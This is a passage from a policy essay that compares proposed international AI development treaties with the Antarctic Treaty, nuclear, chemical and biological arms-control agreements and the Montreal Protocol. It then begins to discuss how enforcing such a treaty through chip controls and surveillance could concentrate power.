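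No one seems to have published a careful argument for using the Antarctic Treaty as a model for AI, although the search for one was limited. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares a possible AI agreement with treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, but not with the Antarctic Treaty. Scher draws precedents from much the same fields in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, looked for lessons for AI in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. People have proposed the Antarctic Treaty as a model for other problems. In the University of Cambridge's *Historic pole of peace deal gives vision for Earth's future*, for example, Paul Berkman recommended it to governments facing climate change. Whether it suits AI depends on what the twelve states that first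 signed it agreed to and what they gave up.

### The terms of 1959

The treaty's fourteen articles, printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), cover the area south of 60° South but do not change rights on the high seas. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

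Territory was harder to agree on. Seven of the twelve states had claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but each kept a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023), which meant it could claim territory later.

Article IV set aside the dispute over territorial claims without settling it. The states that signed neither gave up their own claims nor accepted anyone else's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building another station therefore gives a government no legal advantage over its rivals.

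Only states with a vote can send observers to check compliance. The observers are nationals of the state that sends them, and they may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Under Article VII, they may inspect every station, as well as ships and aircraft at the places where these load or unload. They answer only to the courts of their own country. States must also announce their expeditions, stations and any military personnel in advance. No central body oversees compliance. According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, states carried out more than 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015, or about one a year.

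### Why Cold War rivals signed

The treaty removed a risk for the two superpowers and required them to give up little. Both had set up scientific stations in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, but neither had weapons there. The treaty barred both from bringing any and let each send inspectors to check. History Today's *Securing Antarctica by Treaty* calls the agreement revolutionary because the three states that then had nuclear weapons made a whole continent a nuclear-free zone. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* assesses the treaty more cautiously, noting that it "froze a demilitarized continent in place". It doubts that the same approach would suit the Arctic, where Russia and the United States have been stepping up their military operations.

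The states with territorial claims had their own reasons to sign. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, and either superpower might have made a claim larger than anyone else's. Article IV protected the existing claims from new ones. In return, the claimants let scientists from every signatory work anywhere on the continent, including on land they claimed.

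Antarctica was a stag hunt in which each government preferred shared restraint once it could check on the others, because having the continent to itself was worth so little. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide who leads the world would value winning the race to build it much more.

### Who has a vote

Article IX gives the twelve original signatories a permanent place at the meetings that make the rules. Any member of the United Nations can join the treaty, but a newcomer has a vote only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The voting states, known as consultative parties, decide by consensus whether a newcomer qualifies. A new measure takes effect only once all of them have approved it.

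*Parties*, from the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, lists 58 parties to the treaty. The 29 without a vote may attend the meetings but take no part in decisions. The present consultative parties, which do have a vote, gained it at uneven intervals.

| Period | Present consultative parties that gained the vote |
|---|---|
| 1961 | The twelve original signatories |
| 1977–1981 | Poland, Germany |
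| 1983–1990 | Brazil, India, China, Uruguay, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland, Peru, South Korea, Ecuador, Netherlands |
| 1998–2014 | Bulgaria, Ukraine, Czechia |
| Since 2014 | None |

At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, the consultative parties failed to approve a proposal to admit Canada, Belarus and Turkey to their group, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Canada joined the treaty in 1988 and still has no vote.

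Some states objected to these terms even as they joined, in declarations included in Verdragenbank's *The Antartic Treaty*, a Dutch government record. In 1971 Romania argued that a treaty that concerns the whole international community should be open to every state. In 1980 Uruguay proposed that states negotiate a permanent settlement for Antarctica as legal equals, taking everyone's interests into account. Uruguay gained the vote in 1985, but Romania still doesn't have one.

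### Malaysia's campaign

The strongest challenge came from outside the treaty. In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. He wanted the states with territorial claims to give them up, so that either the UN could administer the continent or those states could hold it in trust for everyone. Governments were then completing a convention that treated the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and Malaysia wanted a similar principle for Antarctica. It called the treaty states an exclusive club. Its diplomats also worried about mining, because the consultative parties had just begun to negotiate rules for it and countries outside the group had no say in who would profit.

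In 1983 Malaysia, together with Antigua and Barbuda, put the "Question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a study. The treaty states replied that any UN member could join. They argued that the treaty had kept Antarctica peaceful and free of nuclear weapons for everyone's benefit, and that reopening it might revive territorial disputes. They also pointed out that the states with a vote were the ones doing the scientific work.

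The two sides could not agree on a common text after 1984. Malaysia and its allies had enough votes to pass resolutions, but most treaty states refused to take part in the voting. The Assembly called for a moratorium on the mining talks until all countries could join them, and repeatedly objected to apartheid South Africa's presence at the consultative meetings. The resolutions were not binding, and the mining talks continued.

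The treaty states did admit more countries. India joined the treaty on 19 August 1983 and gained a vote on 12 September, the same day as Brazil. China followed in 1985. The timing suggests that the consultative parties wanted large developing countries inside the system before the UN debated it, although India and Brazil had also recently begun research in Antarctica. In 1983 the consultative parties also started inviting the other members to their meetings. Of the 17 states that have gained a vote since 1961, 12 did so between 1983 and 1990, when the campaign was at its height.

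Malaysia did not get what it asked for. The Assembly stopped debating Antarctica regularly after 2005, and on 31 October 2011 Malaysia joined the treaty, where it too has no vote. Its campaign probably helped to widen the group of voting countries, but that group kept control.

### From mining rules to a mining ban

In 1988 the consultative parties finished their convention on minerals, which would have let companies apply to mine under strict conditions. Nineteen states signed it, but none ratified it. In 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify it and called for a ban on mining. The convention could not work without Australia, which claims more of the continent than any other state, so the others gave it up.

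They agreed instead to ban mining in the Madrid Protocol of 4 October 1991, which added environmental protections to the treaty. The protocol took effect in 1998 and has no expiry date, although LegaCarta's *Antarctic Treaty* describes the mining ban as lasting 50 years. From 2048, any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol.

This episode is the best evidence in the treaty's history for people who want to slow AI. Governments spent six years writing rules for exploiting a resource, then decided, without a world authority, to leave it in the ground. The episode also complicates the complaint about an exclusive club, because the members all had to agree, which let two of them stop a plan to mine the continent. The General Assembly had also come to support a mining ban, so Malaysia and its allies may have added to the pressure, though they had no part in the decision.

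### The prize was remote

The ban on Antarctic mining cost nobody any income, because no company was extracting minerals there, and nobody knew whether doing so would be profitable. An expert quoted in *Can Antarctica serve as a model for international cooperation on the moon?* said that in Antarctica "extreme conditions and geographical remoteness naturally inhibit the extent of human activities". AI companies, by contrast, already earn large revenues, and their investors have paid for data centres because they expect those revenues to grow.

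A fairer comparison with AI is how states have treated the Antarctic businesses that do make money. Fishing fleets were already working in the Southern Ocean when governments agreed on a convention for marine life in 1980, and that convention limits catches without banning fishing. Tourism is a growing business too. Jiji Press reported that the consultative parties, meeting in Hiroshima, discussed restricting tourism and settled on a resolution urging countries to share information, but such resolutions are not binding.

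The states that have kept miners out for decades have thus been much more lenient with businesses already operating. An AI treaty could do the same by leaving existing services alone and forbidding only what nobody has yet built, as both the MIRI draft and Plan A would at first. But a mining ban doesn't interfere with fishing, whereas AI companies expect to reach superintelligence by improving the products they now sell. Allowing those products but forbidding superintelligence would cost the companies future income that they are already spending money to secure.

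### Claims can be frozen more easily than capabilities

Article IV works because a claim to territory is valuable mainly if other governments recognise it. The signatories agreed that nothing done while the treaty is in force would count towards a claim, which removed much of the reason to compete. But an AI system can write software or break into a network whether or not any government recognises its owner's right to have it. An AI treaty would therefore have to stop the forbidden work itself, and that requires much better inspection.

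Inspecting Antarctica is also easier than inspecting data centres. Antarctica has few stations, and an observer can see a runway or a missile battery. The treaty also lets states set aside the question of whose land the observers are on. Data centres stand on undisputed national territory and are full of trade secrets, and an inspector walking through one cannot see whether the chips are training a model. If states inspected data centres as rarely as they have inspected Antarctica, a secret project could finish between visits.

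Good compliance also proves less than it seems to. In *Decisions at the end of the world*, an analysis of more than 60 years of decisions under the treaty, van Elteren (2026) cautions that states may comply with an agreement because it requires little of them. That may be true here, since breaking the ban on military bases would have meant maintaining one through the Antarctic winter for an uncertain military benefit. Still, the treaty has lasted through some severe tests, including the 1982 Falklands War, when Argentina and Britain both kept to it.

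### Slow rules for a fast technology

The consensus rule makes existing rules hard to change. In Antarctica those rules mostly restrain states, so a state that wants to mine cannot overturn the ban unless the others agree. But a state can also block new protection. At Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China, with Russia's support, blocked the proposal.

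Under an AI treaty, the effect of the same rule would depend on what the treaty limited. A compute cap becomes weaker as methods improve, so a single state could let development continue by blocking a reduction in the cap. Plan A's ceiling on capability would stay where it was until the parties raised it together, so a single state could hold back the whole world by refusing to raise it.

States also revise their binding rules slowly at these meetings. Van Elteren traced 793 decisions and found that states update some rules regularly if the treaty system requires them to. They must begin reviewing the management plan for a protected area at least every five years, and 54% of the binding measures on such sites adopted between 1995 and 2012 were first changed or replaced after five years. Of the non-binding resolutions from the same period, 79% had no recorded change within twelve years. Every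 binding measure since 2015 has concerned a particular site. An annex on liability for environmental damage, adopted in 2005, is still not in force.

A regular review would help an AI treaty, but five years is far too long between reviews. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a compute cap left unchanged for that long would allow systems far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

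Leaving the Antarctic Treaty is slow too, taking at least four years. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to ask for a conference to review the treaty, and a majority there can approve an amendment. The amendment takes effect only if every consultative party ratifies it. If they have not all done so within two years, any member may announce that it is leaving, and its departure takes effect two years later. Finke suggests a notice period of four months for leaving an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. He fears that a country outside the agreement could otherwise catch up with members that were still bound by it. A slower exit would give the others more time to respond to a departure, but it would make governments more reluctant to join.

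### What the first arrivals kept

The twelve original signatories have held their votes for 65 years because they were active in Antarctica in the late 1950s. Unlike later members, they don't have to keep doing research there to keep their votes. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctica, explained* traces the system to "Cold War compromises and colonial-era assumptions". The danger that led the superpowers to negotiate in 1959 has changed greatly since then, but nobody can change the voting rules without the consent of every state that benefits from them.

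Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the group uses its power. The meetings' own rules require the opening session to be public. It usually lasts two or three hours, but Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) found that hosts have only sometimes streamed any of it, and then at most 20 or 30 minutes of ceremonial speeches. Transparency is slowly improving. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the parties published the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting in record time after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. But minutes may not show who stopped a proposal. Van Elteren found a recorded failure to agree for only 41 of 1,595 working papers, and warns that this number cannot show how often states use their veto,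 because objections often go unrecorded.

The rule that countries must do substantial research to gain a vote would be especially awkward in an AI treaty. In Antarctica it rewards work the treaty encourages, but applied to AI it would reward the frontier research the treaty was meant to restrain. If the treaty then stopped that research, no more countries could qualify, and the states that had raced hardest beforehand would keep their votes permanently.

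The Antarctic example does not show that such a group must become a tyranny. The number of voting states has more than doubled, and because they decide by consensus, none of them can rule the others. Their authority is also modest, because the continent they govern has no permanent population. Malaysia could stay outside for half a century and lose very little. A country shut out of decisions about AI could lose far more, because the voting states would decide what its companies could build and which medicines or weapons its rivals would have first.

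## What do arms control and environmental treaties show?

Campaigners for an AI treaty sometimes cite the agreement to leave Antarctica alone, which governments made when the continent was nearly empty. More often they cite agreements about things that governments and companies had already built and wanted to keep, such as battleships, nuclear warheads and the chemicals in refrigerators. Scher uses these precedents in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* only to show that an AI treaty is not a wild idea. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues say a precedent shows that states can adopt a measure, but not that the measure will work.

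| Agreement | What states gave up | How others checked | Who decided | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships above a set tonnage for each navy | Declared inventories and notices, without inspectors | Five naval powers | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | American atomic bombs and all national control of dangerous atomic work | A world authority would have run the dangerous work and inspected the rest | The authority, with no veto over punishment | Never took effect |
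| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five | Inspections, mainly of states without the weapons | Members in conference; the UN Security Council on violations | Still in force; North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Members, by consultation | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Members, by two-thirds vote if necessary | Still in force; use of the chemicals has almost ended |
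| START treaties (1991–2026) | Long-range nuclear weapons above set limits | Inspections, notifications and satellites | Washington and Moscow, by consensus | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections, including of private plants | An elected council of 41 states | Still in force; Syria broke it |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to put the technology under a world authority. The authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. States that cheated would face punishment, and no great power could use its UN veto to escape it.

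The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls later. Each government had reason to fear the other's plan. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

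Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb project in 1945, so he might have rejected any terms. But his government also objected that the United States and its friends would control the authority, much like the present worry about an AI treaty. The MIRI draft and Plan A avoid part of Baruch's difficulty because the United States and China would stop at the same time. The two countries would still have to agree on who ran the controls.

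### Five states with the bomb and everyone else without it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. Under the treaty, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

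In return, the other members received two promises. The first was that they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from states that had the technology. The second was Article VI, in which all members, including the five, agreed "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and names no body to judge whether the negotiations are in good faith.

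The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. These states must open all their nuclear material to the agency, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to offer. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five can veto a response.

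India has never joined the NPT, and its officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. That charge has become harder to answer over time. Until 1995 the states without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because the treaty ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in exchange for further promises, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect. Any amendment to the NPT needs the consent of all five nuclear states.

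In 2017, many states without nuclear weapons wrote their own treaty banning them for everyone. It has 95 signatories, but Finke notes that none of them has nuclear weapons. Like Malaysia's resolutions on Antarctica, the treaty expresses what most governments want but doesn't bind the few that would have to change.

Defenders of the NPT can point to large reductions. At the height of the Cold War, the United States and Russia each had about 12,000 nuclear weapons aimed at the other, and their last treaty cut this to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators (NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026)). The NPT has probably also limited the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. The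 NPT does not deserve all the credit, because American promises to defend allies also gave many countries less reason to build their own bombs.

Inspectors have missed important violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Iran accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal, and Wasil and colleagues report that it initially kept complying after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Both countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted having them and never joined the NPT. Governments without nuclear weapons may see such enforcement as another privilege of those that have them.

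Giving up weapons has not always made a country safer. In the 1990s Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

A halt on AI could create a similar division without naming any privileged states. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's training limit, and those would stay in use. Other countries could rent these models, or download the ones with public weights, but they could not build their own equivalents.

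The NPT also shows how an AI treaty could cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its members, so none is privileged, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in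 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

For more than a decade, the Soviet state kept a workforce quiet that was about as large as Scher's estimate for frontier AI, so whistleblowers may not reliably expose secret AI research. This concern applies more to a research ban than to limits on chips, because a large data centre is easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues say the US was worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors in their data centres.

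The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can overcome this objection. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. States declared 97 former weapons factories, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But inspectors mostly check what states declare. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent, and the British government blamed Russia, which had supposedly destroyed all its chemical weapons the year before.

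### Fixed limits between rivals

The Washington Naval Treaty gave the five largest navies unequal limits. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships, including some still under construction. No inspectors checked compliance, but battleships are hard to hide. The navies then competed to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

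Many Japanese officers resented a limit three fifths the size of the American one. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. The treaty is the closest precedent for Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will not accept permanent second place. But Japan accepted the lower limit for 14 years, which would be long enough for Plan A but not for a halt of several decades.

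The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) gave Washington and Moscow equal limits and much better information about each other. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each could deploy 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. They inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus, without an outside body.

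These arrangements failed because of a separate dispute. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance any more. Putin later offered to keep the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, and Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. An AI treaty between the United States and China could fail in the same way, perhaps over Taiwan.

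China's growth as a third nuclear power also made renewal harder. Trump wants China in any new agreement. China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, and it says they must make deep cuts before it will accept limits. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms control in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first such talks between leaders since the treaty lapsed. They promised further dialogue but announced no concrete agreement (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

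When nuclear limits end, governments still have some time to react. Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. But a country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could immediately start a training run that the treaty had forbidden.

### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent because its members made it stricter as they learned more. The original 1987 agreement only halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. By 1992 the members had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply, and a fund paid for much of their switch to other chemicals.

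Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can speed up the reductions for a chemical the treaty already covers, provided they include most of the richer and most of the poorer countries. The new schedule then binds every member without further ratification. In practice the members have reached agreement without a vote, but no single state can block a change, whereas one can under the Antarctic Treaty. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to keep lowering a compute cap. That rule would let a majority impose limits on a country that had voted against them.

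Members also stopped trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a strong reason to join. The MIRI draft would use trade in AI chips in much the same way. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air that could be measured from a distance.

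Giving up CFCs was a small sacrifice. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large. He also contrasts the CFC market with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025, but that exaggerates the difference because it compares a market's size with the value of a company's shares. More important, chemical companies could make and sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that gives up superintelligence has no obvious substitute to sell.

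### Why MIRI prefers a wartime alliance

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that none of these treaties explains why rivals would accept a halt that requires them to give up so much. Non-proliferation stops more countries from acquiring a dangerous technology but lets those that already have it keep it. MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence.

The essay therefore compares its proposal to a defensive coalition, in which rivals join forces against an urgent common threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and the Western powers fought beside the Soviet Union against Hitler. China's Nationalists and Communists paused their civil war to resist Japan. The Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output at its peak. If governments came to see superintelligence as a comparable threat, the cost of a halt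 would look small.

MIRI also prefers this comparison because a coalition aims to defeat a threat, whereas deterrence would leave it in place. It thinks some developers, tempted by unlimited wealth and power, would take any risk to build superintelligence, so others would have to make the work impossible. Coalitions can also plan for what comes afterwards, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system during the war.

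The comparison with the Allies' alliance against Hitler has weaknesses, some of which MIRI admits. Critics could say that the threat from superintelligence isn't clear, isn't external, or can't be defeated. The Allies joined forces after Hitler's armies had already crossed borders, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

None of MIRI's seven examples lasted more than ten years, and a halt might need to last several decades. Wartime partners tend to stop cooperating once the danger has passed. China's civil war resumed, and the Cold War began soon after Germany's defeat. The wartime comparison also strengthens the worry that the countries leading a treaty would entrench their own power. The main Allies gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council in 1945, and they still have them.

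### How AI differs

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI. The chemical and ozone treaties show that states can regulate private industry, but AI is already spread much more widely. Discussing the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a model, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that few people had rockets then, but businesses everywhere now use algorithms. The useful and dangerous abilities of AI are also hard to separate. A country can have nuclear power stations without having a bomb, whereas a more capable AI system is usually both more useful and more dangerous.

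An AI treaty could be easier to keep than a nuclear one, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger its makers too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. But leaders would have to believe in the danger, and even then they might trust their own precautions. Soviet officials knew that germs could escape and infect their own people, yet they continued their biological weapons programme after an anthrax leak killed people in Sverdlovsk.

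AI methods change much faster than weapons did. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is no more destructive today than it was then. A fixed compute cap, however, would restrict AI less and less as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nearly five million in 14 years, which is how long the naval limits lasted. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

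In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the researcher Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because nobody can inspect an AI model the way they can inspect a reactor. He would settle for rules that help each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. Such rules are easier to keep, but they would not slow AI down. His objection is weaker against a compute cap, since inspectors can count chips even if they cannot tell what a model can do. START shows that rivals with little trust in each other can keep to burdensome limits for years when each can check on the other.

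### The agreements people forget

A list of precedents makes agreement between rivals look easier than it is if it includes only agreements that took effect. Finke's survey covers eight cases and Wasil and colleagues' covers five, and all of them took effect. Both surveys omit the Baruch Plan and the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in 1932 with about 60 countries and collapsed after Germany walked out. They also omit START II, which was signed in 1993 but never took effect.

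The surviving treaties also tend to cover things states could do without. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, because its leaders saw little military use for such weapons. This restraint is weak evidence of whether a government would give up a technology it expected to decide the balance of power.

The record can also understate how common restraint is, because people rarely remember weapons that nobody built. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States never made it. Most countries that explored building nuclear weapons gave up. But many of these governments acted alone and for their own reasons, so their decisions are weaker evidence that rivals can hold each other to a treaty.

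## How could a treaty concentrate power?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five governments keep nuclear weapons while its other members promised not to acquire them. Critics of an AI treaty fear a worse outcome, in which its enforcers come to control everyone else and cannot be removed. Some supporters of a slowdown share this fear, including Carlsmith, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI development but calls concentrated power his most salient concern about doing so.

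The danger of concentrating power is greatest with international agreements. A treaty is meant to make everyone else stop too, and the pressure to centralise comes mainly from having to do that.

### Caplan and the totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument before the campaign for an AI treaty began, in a chapter on totalitarianism for a book about global catastrophes. In advance extracts on Econlib (2005), he asked why the worst dictatorships had not lasted. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

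Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have trouble finding reliable successors. If a totalitarian state competes with free ones, its rising officials have to learn from the outside world or the state falls behind. But officials who have seen the outside world may stop believing in the system. If no free states were left, the regime could keep its officials ignorant without falling behind. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helped dictators solve the problem of succession.

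The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discussing Caplan's chapter, points out that a world dictatorship would also have no rival to overthrow it and no freer neighbour for its subjects to envy. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. One scenario that particularly scared him was that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for creating it. He admitted that the figure was a guess and that he had never lost sleep over the possibility. The estimate covers every route to world tyranny, so we can infer little from it about how much danger an AI treaty would add.

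A treaty's members would keep their own armies, courts and laws, so the treaty would not be a world government. Caplan's argument therefore applies only if the means of enforcing the treaty could grow into a world government, or let one member dominate the others.

### Bostrom and the vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explained why people might want such strong controls. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states gain policing that could stop almost any individual and the world gains governance that could stop almost any state. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

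To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom imagined that everyone had to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a constant feed to AI systems, which would alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that governments could monitor everyone in the world this way for $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom also warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured that government, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He did not judge whether the benefits of these powers outweigh the dangers, so both supporters and critics of strong controls can cite his paper.

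### Control of chips

A treaty that limits training has to control chips, which could give officials the power to decide who uses them. As businesses, hospitals and armies come to depend on AI, those decisions would affect far more than frontier research. Officials could supply their allies and withhold chips from rivals or critics. Anyone they refused could not buy chips elsewhere, because the treaty would have outlawed any other supply. People would have more to lose by opposing the officials as the economy relied more on AI.

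Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, which few people find oppressive. But large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. People use electricity for almost everything, but inspectors don't need to know what they do with it because they can monitor the enrichment plants and reactors instead.

The same AI chip can analyse medical scans, answer customers' questions or help to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would have to look at what users were doing to tell these uses apart. Nobody has found a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses while keeping nearly all the others private. One specialist who had advised the US government on chip export controls searched for such a method for months and concluded that it probably did not exist.

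A treaty could therefore create a danger comparable to the one it was meant to prevent. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the treaty and d the amount by which the treaty reduces it. Let q be the extra chance of permanent tyranny that the treaty creates. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the treaty is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p

If the AI risk is 20% and the treaty adds a 5% chance of tyranny, it must reduce the AI risk by more than 4.2 percentage points to be worth having. If it adds a 10% chance, the reduction must be more than 8.9 points. A treaty that added 20% would not be worth having even if it removed the AI risk completely. Some critics think a tyranny full of suffering could be worse than extinction, in which case the treaty would have to reduce the AI risk by even more. They also think this is a bad time to create such powers, because democracy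 is weakening in many places and a leader who wanted to abuse them would be more likely to succeed.

The best reply is that inspectors can track chips without deciding who uses them. For example, a data centre whose connections were too slow for large training runs could sell computing to any customer without inspectors seeing the work. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi defends export controls and dismisses talk of a totalitarian surveillance state as "Obvious Nonsense", because governments already enforce similar rules in many industries. That argument is good for licences and registers but weaker for a treaty that put nearly the whole supply of a general-purpose resource under joint control.

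This objection applies most strongly to Plan A, which would give two governments joint control of new chips and let either one stop the work in a licensed data centre. The MIRI draft would gather chips in monitored sites, while Miotti's would only require states to report them. Under both drafts, officials would decide whether to approve the larger training runs that aren't banned outright.

### Surveillance that reaches opponents

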